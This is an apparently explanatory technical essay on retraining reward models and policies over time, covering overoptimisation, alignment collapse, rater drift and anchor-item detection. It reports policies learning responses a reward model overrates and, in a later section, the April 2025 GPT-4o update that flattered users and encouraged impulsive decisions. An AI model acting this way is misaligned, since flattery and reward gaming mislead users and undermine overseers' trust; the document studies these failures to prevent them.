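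The weights can become extremely unequal because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 50-token response becomes 10% more probable, the response becomes 117 times as probable. A few comparisons can then dominate the fit. The bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove on the reward model's error also grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. They therefore raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments, which reduces a ratio of 117 to 1.005 and a ratio of $e^{100}$ to 1.11.

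The reward model is retrained after every 100,000 responses, and the latest policy becomes the new reference model because the reward model should now be most reliable near that policy. The table shows how often a separate, larger reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
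|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains are large on summaries and small on chat. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with ordinary training to 70.4% with three stages. Only the first row averages several runs.

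Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the reference model. In a single-run test on summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference model while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The test did not include a reward model retrained with equal weights. The flattened weights are nearly equal, so some of the remaining gain could come from replacing the reward model with a newly trained one, which may have different random errors.

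### Which shifts fresh comparisons cover

New comparisons also sample prompts, responses and labels, and each has to match current use. Sampling responses from the current policy covers response shift. A developer who buys new comparisons between other companies' models gets recent labels but may learn little about their own policy's responses.

Fresh comparisons cover prompt shift only if their prompts come from current use. If an assistant first used in offices is now also used in schools, but raters still compare responses to office prompts, weekly retraining will improve the reward model's scoring of algebra explanations only by chance.

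Correcting for preference shift requires raters who represent the people the model serves. If the original office workers choose between the latest policy's answers to the delivery drivers' latest questions, the drivers will still get thorough replies when they want two lines. Changes in the raters themselves are also a problem, because retraining passes them on to the model.

Live feedback can meet all three conditions, since users judge the current model's responses to their own prompts. However, people influence it in proportion to how much they use the product. A programmer who receives 50 suggestions a day has 50 times the influence of one who receives a single suggestion, and someone who has stopped using the product has none. If the drivers stopped using the assistant because its replies were too long, the remaining feedback would make long replies look more popular than they are.

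### Repeated rounds with simulated raters

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of the loop, using a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained reward models with only 70 million or 160 million parameters so that these could not reproduce the gold model's preferences exactly, just as reward models cannot exactly reproduce human judgement. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps against the new reward model. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

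In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model in each round, the gold score in the fourth round stayed above zero even at large divergences. This held even when the reward model used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh comparisons helped even without increasing the number used.

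Training on the comparisons from all rounds, which totalled 4,000 by the fourth round, worked best. A sample of 1,000 from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, so the advantage probably came mainly from having more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did worse than training on all the comparisons when the reward models were smaller, but came close when they were larger.

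Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which leaves later training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

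Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setting. Over the rounds, the average scores of the reward model and the gold model grew closer, but the distributions of their scores still diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point. A developer who compared only averages could miss errors on the highest-scoring responses, which influence policy training most.

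The gold model's preferences never changed, which favours keeping all the old comparisons. Suppose instead that, over four equally large rounds, 90% of raters preferred the thorough reply in each of the first three but only 10% did in the fourth. The thorough reply would still win 70% of the combined comparisons, so a reward model trained on all of them would favour it.

#### Updating after every batch

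Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, shortened the interval between updates much further. At Google DeepMind, they trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulating the raters. They compared four procedures:

- Offline training collects every comparison on the original model's responses, then trains the reward model and policy once.
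- Periodic training collects 25,600 comparisons at a time on the latest policy's responses, then retrains both models from their original starting points on all the data so far.
- Online training adjusts both models after every 64 comparisons.
- Information-directed training also updates after every 64 comparisons, but chooses which responses to compare. It samples 16 responses to a prompt and uses 100 small networks to predict the preference between each pair. The simulated rater then judges the pair on which the predictions vary most.

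All three alternatives beat offline training, and information-directed training did best. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training on 200,000. The choice of pair matters because some comparisons are much more informative than others. For example, when asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the model gave several versions of the same answer. Comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would teach the reward model almost nothing about which answer is right, but comparing "positive" with "Neutral" would be informative.

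Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons with this method would match a billion offline. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data tested, so it is highly speculative. The tenfold gain is based on measured results, but it combines the benefits of fresh responses and better-chosen pairs. The same simulator also supplied the training labels and scored the final responses. Because its preferences and the collection of prompts were both fixed, the experiment tested only response shift, as did Wolf and colleagues'.

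Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the policy update. Normally, if the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating B, the update raises A's probability and lowers B's, with strengths of +0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number to both strengths, so adding 0.05 would give +0.25 and −0.15. They do not explain why this helps. One possibility is that lowering B's probability shifts some of it to responses that nobody has compared, and the addition reduces this effect.

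Online training continues from the latest policy, which was the least reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because of how far the policy moves between reward model updates. Wolf and colleagues trained their policy for thousands of steps against one reward model, and the resulting damage carried over to the next round. Asghari and colleagues gave their reward model comparisons on the policy's new responses after every small change to the policy. Frequent updates may therefore make it safe to continue from the latest policy, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

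### Updating both models without new labels

Frequent labelling is expensive, so some methods update the reward model with labels that the models generate themselves. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) first train the policy with DPO on responses that the reward model has ranked. They then collect one response to each prompt from the policy before this training and one from the policy after it, label the newer response as better, and train the reward model on these pairs. Finally, they train the policy again with the updated reward model.

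An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 54.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, after adjusting for length. Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, where the results were not adjusted for length, the first model won 38.4%, compared with 34.7% for repeated DPO, but its responses were also about a fifth longer.

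The labels are reliable only if training improved the policy. If the policy has learned to write responses that the reward model overrates, the new labels train the reward model to score them even higher. Shi and colleagues remove pairs where the old reward model scores the newer response much lower, but overrated responses have high scores and pass this filter. Shi and colleagues also use the old reward model to choose which version of the policy to keep. Their experiment updated the reward model only once, so it does not show whether errors accumulate over many rounds.

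*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that updates the reward model throughout policy training. An additional output of the reward model estimates the average score for each prompt. Training raises the scores of responses above this estimate, lowers the scores of those below it, and leaves out responses close to it. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of policies trained with the reward model rose from 51.68% to 54.24%.

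SAVE mostly reinforces the reward model's existing ranking, which may make its scores clearer on the responses the policy now generates. It cannot detect when a confident ranking is wrong. Neither method adds new human judgements, so neither can adapt to a shift in preferences.

### When the policy shapes its next reward model

Even with human labels, the policy influences what the next reward model learns, because it writes the responses that raters compare. Composer's broken tool calls are a simple case, because they kept the policy's likely failures out of the training data. A policy could also open every reply with praise for the question. Both responses in every pair would then contain the praise, so the comparisons wouldn't show whether people like it, and a reward model that overrates praise could keep doing so.

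Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this feedback as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first and a follower makes the best reply. The policy is the leader, and the follower is the reward model that developers retrain on its responses. Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed. A leader that took retraining into account would maximise a different reward:

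$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the influence of a response, meaning how the reward model's parameters would change if the response had slightly more weight in retraining. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing those parameters most increases the policy's average reward. Their inner product therefore measures how much giving the response more weight would raise or lower the policy's future rewards. Gauthier and colleagues call this the steering term and argue that leaving it out can cause alignment collapse, in which the policy produces poor responses with high scores and retraining on them reinforces the errors.

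Computing the exact term is impractical for a large model, so their method, foresighted policy optimisation, considers only how retraining on a response would change that response's own score. If the reward model learns from direct ratings with squared error, the policy maximises

$$r - \gamma\,(r-U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2,$$

where $U$ is the response's true value to people, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The squared gradient length measures how easily retraining can change the score. Suppose that $\gamma\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2 = 0.5$ for two responses. A flattering answer scores 3 but is worth 1, so its corrected score is 2. An accurate answer that scores 2.5 and is worth 2.5 keeps its score and becomes the better choice.

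The simplified correction always penalises overrated responses. The exact steering term may not, because it depends on the policy's average reward. A response could gain from the exact term if retraining on that response made the reward model overrate many others. Gauthier and colleagues describe the foresighted policy as naturally self-correcting, but the simplification may make this reliable.

True values are unknown in practice, so another version of the method compares the last two reward models. If a response's score fell from 2.0 to 1.6 in the latest retraining, the method treats 1.6 as still too high and lowers it further. The pairwise version applies the same idea to the score gap between two responses.

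In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training approached the best response and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. However, the correction used the true values, which were not available to ordinary training. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and a larger one substantially improved ordinary training. This finding agrees with Ackermann and colleagues' emphasis on misspecification and may also explain why Wolf and colleagues saw overoptimisation decrease over the rounds. Their most successful setting kept all the old comparisons and restarted the policy, whereas this simulation kept only 50 recent examples and let the policy continue.

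Gauthier and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds, with another language model supplying the preferences. For each prompt, the policy generated eight responses and trained on the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. A separate model judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Correction | Wins against ordinary training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
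|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Compares successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

A developer could use only the second correction, and the evidence for it is weak. Its win rate falls to 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 is from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Neither test accounts for variation between training runs. The win rates compare two trained models, so they do not show whether the ordinary one had collapsed. Both corrections also depend on the labels being right. If the raters have begun to favour flattering answers, a flattering answer no longer counts as overrated.

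## How raters' judgements drift and reach the model

Retraining on new comparisons copies rater drift into the model along with any real change in what users want. Researchers in educational measurement have long studied this drift, because an essay should get the same mark whenever someone grades it. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* cites six studies in which raters' characteristics changed between test sessions, also called "differential rater functioning over time".

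### Where drift comes from

Some drift happens within a single session. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* compares the scores that examiners in clinical skills exams gave to the same recorded performances. Examiners who saw a recording late in the sequence scored it 1.3 points (6.2%) lower than those who saw it early. Fatigue or a standard that rises during the day could explain this. The study found no evidence of a contrast effect, in which a strong performance makes the next one look worse.

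Raters also learn as they work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then labelled the same texts again after a long period of similar work. They had become faster, but their new labels often differed from their old ones, with agreement averaging 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of these changes may be corrections. But agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, and it should have risen clearly if everyone had learned the same standard.

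Reading a model's responses can change what a rater looks for. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs, mostly for a task of extracting entity names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, just to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The study was small and each session lasted about an hour, so it shows that criteria can change quickly but not how far they would drift over months of paid rating.

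One of these cases looks like habituation to the model's style. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to pass outputs if most of the entities were proper nouns. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the question of whether people's criteria had really changed or whether they were reacting to the outputs in front of them. A reaction to the outputs would be more troublesome in continual fine-tuning, because each new policy could then change the standard that raters apply to it. For example, raters who have read hundreds of replies that end with a summary might start to mark down replies without one.

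The pool of raters can change even if no individual does. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently for years, but if a contractor hires more people who look for emotional support, the average label moves towards it. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Ordinary turnover would probably have a smaller effect, because it doesn't select annotators by consistency.

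Developers cause two further changes. They may revise the rating guidelines, for example by telling raters to penalise unsupported claims. This deliberately changes what the model should do, so the new labels are right and the old ones are out of date. They may also replace hired raters with users, which changes the people, their reasons for answering and often the question, since a user typically gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one response instead of comparing two. Whether a change of people counts as rater drift depends on whom the model should serve. If the new raters resemble the users more closely than the old ones, following them is an improvement.

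### What cancels in a comparison

The simplest kind of drift is a change in severity, in which a rater becomes harsher or more generous towards everything. Suppose that a rater at time $t$ adds the same amount $b_t$ to the score of every response. In a comparison the addition disappears:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big((r_1 + b_t) - (r_2 + b_t)\big) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

The chance of a thumbs-up, however, is $\sigma(r + b_t)$. A response with a score of 0 gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time when $b_t = 0$ and 73% of the time when $b_t = 1$, even though the response and its ranking against others are the same.

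A more generous mood among raters would do little harm if it raised the rewards of all possible responses equally, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy the same. In continual fine-tuning, though, the responses change along with the raters. If the latest policy uses more headings and the raters happen to have become more generous since the last round, a reward model fitted to all the thumbs-up ratings can learn to reward headings. Raters' severity also matters when developers compare a rating with a fixed cut-off, as Cursor does in effect by showing an edit only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Comparing two responses cancels out a rater's severity only if the same person judges both at the same time, so it may not cancel in pairs that a developer builds from ratings given on different days.

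*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, contains a small real example of drift. One annotator marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the change affected every category of paper alike, so it affected the differences between categories less than it affected the overall rate.

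Much of the evidence from educational measurement concerns severity. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scorers became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The net effect on students was less than one scaled-score point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Even this trait-by-trait drift would cancel in a comparison if it added the same amount to both essays' scores. The result is reassuring about trained scorers with a detailed rubric, but it provides little evidence about the kinds of drift that comparisons don't cancel.

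One kind of drift is a loss of accuracy. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) found that some raters on an English literature exam became more or less accurate as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the score categories. If tiredness makes a rater respond only half as strongly to differences in quality, a true reward gap of 1 looks like a gap of 0.5, and the better response wins 62% of comparisons instead of 73%. The responses are still ranked in the right order, but the preference looks weaker. This drift is hard to detect. In the simulations in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford had a better than even chance of detecting practice or fatigue effects only when the effects were very large.

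### When the weights change

The most harmful kind of drift changes how much each quality counts. Take two responses that are equal except that A is more accurate by 1 and B is warmer by 1. In the first period raters give accuracy a weight of 1.5 and warmth a weight of 0.5, so A leads by 1.0 and wins 73% of comparisons. In the second period the weights are 1.0 and 1.2. A now trails by 0.2 and wins 45%. If the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from the two periods, A wins 59% of them, and the best-fitting reward gap is

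$$\log\frac{0.59}{0.41} \approx 0.37.$$

The last column of the table shows how often the best policy would produce A instead of B at $\beta = 0.1$ if the reference model produced them equally often.

| Comparisons | Reward gap in favour of A | A's win rate | Policy's share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 1.0 | 73% | over 99% |
| Second period | −0.2 | 45% | 12% |
| Both, pooled equally | 0.37 | 59% | 98% |

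The pooled gap describes neither period. The gap should be 1.0 if the raters have drifted and users still want accuracy, but −0.2 if users have come to value warmth more, in which case the pooled policy produces the wrong response nearly every time. A would keep its majority in the pooled data until more than 82% of the comparisons came from the second period. Giving older comparisons less weight would shift the majority sooner, but the model would then follow rater drift just as quickly as a real change in preferences.

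Thumbs-up ratings have the same problem. Suppose a plain response gets a thumbs-up half the time, A adds only accuracy to it, and B adds only warmth. A's approval then falls from 82% to 73% between the periods, while B's rises from 62% to 77%.

### Why more data does not remove a shared drift

Larger datasets reduce random errors because mistakes in opposite directions offset each other. When many raters drift in the same direction, there is nothing to offset the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, express this with two quantities: the fraction $f$ of labels that raters give in a changed state, and the amount $\delta$ by which that state moves the probability of choosing a response. If the original probability is $p_0$, the dataset shows

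$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

The number of labels does not appear in the formula. With the illustrative values $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53–47, and the fitted reward gap is about 0.12 instead of zero.

With 100 comparisons of such pairs, the standard error of the win rate is five percentage points, so a shift of three points is too small to detect reliably. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, and the reward model learns the erroneous shift quite precisely. Policy training then amplifies it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3, so a policy that should produce two responses equally often produces one of them 77% of the time.

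Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of difficult material may also make correlated judgements. This does not change the average shift in the formula, but it makes any shift harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each giving one label, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The number of independent labels that would carry the same information is

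$$\frac{1000}{1 + (200-1)\times 0.1} \approx 48.$$

The standard error is then about seven points instead of 1.6. A developer who assumed independence could mistake random variation within a few groups for a real change in preferences.

Ordinary testing also misses drift that raters share. Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons, and if the same raters made those comparisons, a model that has learned the drift scores better than one that has not.

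### Evidence that raters change

The clearest measurements of drift come from tasks with correct answers. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined records of 2,571 crowd workers who sorted small photographs into ten categories for the CIFAR-10H dataset. Each worker labelled 200 images in a known order, with ten attention checks mixed in, and average accuracy was 94.9%. For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second hundred images. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images do not explain the falls.

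Nine of the 18 workers passed the attention checks. One of them got nine of the ten checks right but fell to about 15% accuracy for a stretch around the hundredth image before recovering, so attention checks can miss a serious lapse. But the 18 are only 0.7% of the workers, and their lapses came at different times. In a preference dataset, such lapses would act mostly as random noise, which weakens what the model learns without biasing it in one direction.

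Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. This change appears in the group average, unlike the lapses of a few crowd workers. It could reflect a loss of accuracy or a change in severity, since specificity would also fall if the radiologists had become more willing to flag every kind of case.

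Evidence on interpretive judgements is weaker, because there is no correct answer to measure against. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) notes that agreement between annotators declined across batches of NaijaSenti, a sentiment dataset in Nigerian languages, but that the dataset's creators did not investigate why. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Chance-corrected agreement between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began and only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels.

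The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes. The expert applied the same written categories differently from one reading to the next, as raters would have to do for "helpful" to change meaning under unchanged guidelines. But this was one person on an unusual task, and three readings are too few to separate steady drift from ordinary inconsistency. The label changes also had no overall direction that a reward model could learn. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some raters have no settled preference to drift from and make one up when asked.

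No study described here measures a shared drift among the raters of a preference-trained model, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose one. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice. This would change how much raters value each quality of a reply, so it would still affect their judgements when they compare replies. The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for such replies grows with exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires company records of who rated what and when.

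Outsiders could instead audit the models with the proposed set of 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral and the rest about trauma, loneliness or borderline safety cases. If the hypothesis is right, the validating style should be concentrated in responses to the distress prompts rather than appearing everywhere as general warmth. However, deliberately training a model to comfort distressed users would produce the same pattern. The planned pilot compares three training stages of one open model and tests only whether the measurements work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results and acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not people who rank responses.

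### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of new feedback making a deployed model worse is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI said in early May 2025 that it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT a year earlier, each involving further training. It released the April update over two days, 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

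OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

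The tests before release gave little warning. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on tests did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it has since called the wrong decision.

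The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would probably do well in such a trial.

OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching how people used the model, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

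In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it said that it would also change its release process. It would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good, test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

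This was a change of feedback source and not, on the available evidence, rater drift. OpenAI does not report that any group of people began to judge the same responses differently. Users may have liked agreement just as much a year earlier, when their ratings did not form this part of the reward. The effect on training was still the same as if raters had come to value accuracy less and warmth more, because the combined signal now rewarded agreement more. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account describes a version trained with the other changes but without the new signal.

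It was also not a clear case of preference shift, even though the ratings came from the model's own users. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, and a user who enjoys being told to quit their job may think differently a month later. Long-term satisfaction would therefore be a better target, but it takes much longer to observe than a click, so developers who retrain every few hours could not measure it before the next retraining.

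## Detecting rater drift and weighting old feedback against new

Developers can look for rater drift by giving raters the same comparisons again. The prompts and responses in these anchor items never change, so if raters judge them differently a year later, the responses cannot be the reason. Developers cannot rule this out with new comparisons, because the policy's responses change along with the raters.

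### Anchor items

Suppose raters preferred the more accurate response in 70% of anchor comparisons last year, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 65%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of independent judgements needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.70\times0.30 + 0.65\times0.35\big)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}370.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the detection rate. Judgements by the same rater tend to resemble each other, which raises the number of judgements needed. If each rater judges 20 anchors with a correlation of 0.05 between those judgements, the developer needs about 2,700 judgements. Having the same raters judge the same pairs in both periods lowers the number needed, because their stable disagreements cancel. If 15% of judgements switch away from the accurate response and 10%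 switch towards it, about 780 judgements, each made twice, are enough.

The choice of anchor pairs can matter more than their number. In the earlier example of raters moving from accuracy towards warmth, about 45 independent judgements per period would detect the fall in the accurate response's win rate from 73% to 45%. If two responses differed only in accuracy, the more accurate one's win rate would fall from 82% to 73%, and detecting that would take about 360 judgements per period. Anchors should therefore include pairs that set one quality against another.

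Raters may recognise a repeated pair and give their old answer again, which hides drift. Developers can reduce this by mixing anchors among new comparisons and leaving long gaps between repeats. Each round needs some new anchors as well as old ones, because the current policy may write in a style that none of the old anchors contains, and developers then cannot use them to detect a change in how raters judge that style.

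#### Selection that looks like drift

Exam boards use a similar design, which Donoghue, McClellan and Hess describe in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. The current scorers rescore a sample of exam papers from an earlier round. Analysts can find drift that never happened because they often select the papers by their original scores.

The same mistake is easy to make with comparisons. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, 70% of raters would choose response A, and nobody's judgement changes. The developer keeps as anchors the roughly 700 pairs in which the first rater chose A. When other raters judge these pairs a year later, they choose A in about 490. The share choosing A falls from 100% to 70% only because of how the developer picked the pairs.

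Donoghue and Sgammato correct for this in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025) by collecting a second score in the first period and using it as the baseline. In the example, a second rater in the first year would also have chosen A about 490 times, so the apparent drift disappears. They simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 responses. The usual test was reliable only when the sample kept the scores in their original proportions. When the sample had equal numbers from each score category, it raised far too many false alarms. The corrected tests raised them in about 2% of cases.

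### Separating raters, responses and time

If new raters and new responses arrive together, either could explain a change in the labels. Developers can separate the two causes by having new raters label old comparisons and continuing raters label new ones. Suppose the thorough response won 70% of anchor comparisons a year ago. If continuing raters still choose it 70% of the time but new raters choose it 60% of the time, the pool of raters has changed. If both groups now choose it 60% of the time, the continuing raters have changed too. If both groups still choose it in 70% of anchor comparisons but only 50% of new ones, the responses have probably changed.

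Rounds of feedback need to share both raters and tasks, because either kind of overlap can fail. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* uses shared raters and tasks to put two rounds of a test on one scale, and simulates what happens when about half of them change between rounds. A developer who relied only on shared raters could mistake a change in their standards for a change in the responses.

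Within a round, presenting items in random order helps to separate changes in the rater from changes in the material. For *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) had ten raters mark 134 essays over four days, with a different random order for each rater. The essays should then be about equally good each day, so a steady trend in one rater's marks suggests that the rater has changed. Responses cannot be randomly ordered across a whole year of preference training, because the current policy's responses did not exist at the start.

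#### Models with a time term

A statistical model can use such data to estimate how severe each rater was in each period. The simplest version has one time effect for everybody, which misses raters who move in opposite directions. A more detailed version estimates a separate severity $b_{rt}$ for rater $r$ in period $t$, but these estimates are noisy when each rater marks few items. Uto therefore links each period to the one before:

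$$b_{rt} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(b_{r,t-1},\, s_r^2\big).$$

Each rater's severity is its previous value plus a random change whose typical size is $s_r$, so a rater with a large $s_r$ drifts a lot. In simulations, linking each severity to the previous one reduced the error in the estimated severities by about a third, both when every rater marked every essay and when only two raters marked each one. The simulated drift followed the same model, so the gain may be smaller with real raters.

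Severity cancels in comparisons, so a version for preference data would instead track how much each rater values each quality:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{rkt}\,\big[f_k(y_1)-f_k(y_2)\big]\Big),$$

where $f_k$ measures quality $k$ in a response and $w_{rkt}$ is the weight that rater $r$ gives it in period $t$. This requires measurements of every quality and many judgements per rater. No time term can replace the anchors, because if all the raters and all the responses change together, the model cannot tell which of them caused the change in the labels.

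Careful monitoring does not always find general drift. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* tracks raters' accuracy on responses with known scores, allowing each rater a separate time trend. The average effect of time was close to zero, and the variance between responses was about eight times the variance between raters.

### A study with one repeated anchor

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether tuning to human ratings produces a lasting improvement. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. In each wave, each participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper in their field, in random order. The published idea served as an anchor. It was the same in both waves, and participants did not know it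 would return.

Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues fitted an automatic evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose a second set of AI ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100. Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but ratings of the unchanged control rose by 0.44 points, so the first rise alone does not show that the tuning worked. Each participant's change on the AI ideas minus their change on the control averaged −0.156, with a 95% interval from −0.766 to 0.454.

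Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was transient. The interval supports the weaker conclusion that the study found no clear improvement after the correction. It includes a loss of three-quarters of a point, no effect, and a gain larger than the original 0.29. It is evidence only against gains well above 0.45. The standard error was about 0.3, so the true improvement would have had to be about 0.85 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

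The drift is uncertain too. The interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so chance could explain the rise. In a separate group, 24 participants rated the same seven ideas in both waves, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points (−0.24 to 0.51).

The AI ideas provide another check, because on average 2.78 of the six appeared in both waves. Among ideas that appeared in only one wave, the second set scored 0.57 points higher than the first, or 0.12 higher after the correction. The overall rise was only 0.29, so ratings of the repeated AI ideas must have stayed almost the same. If the researchers had become 0.44 points more generous, those ratings should have risen too. The correction may therefore have removed some real improvement, although this is a rough calculation from averages.

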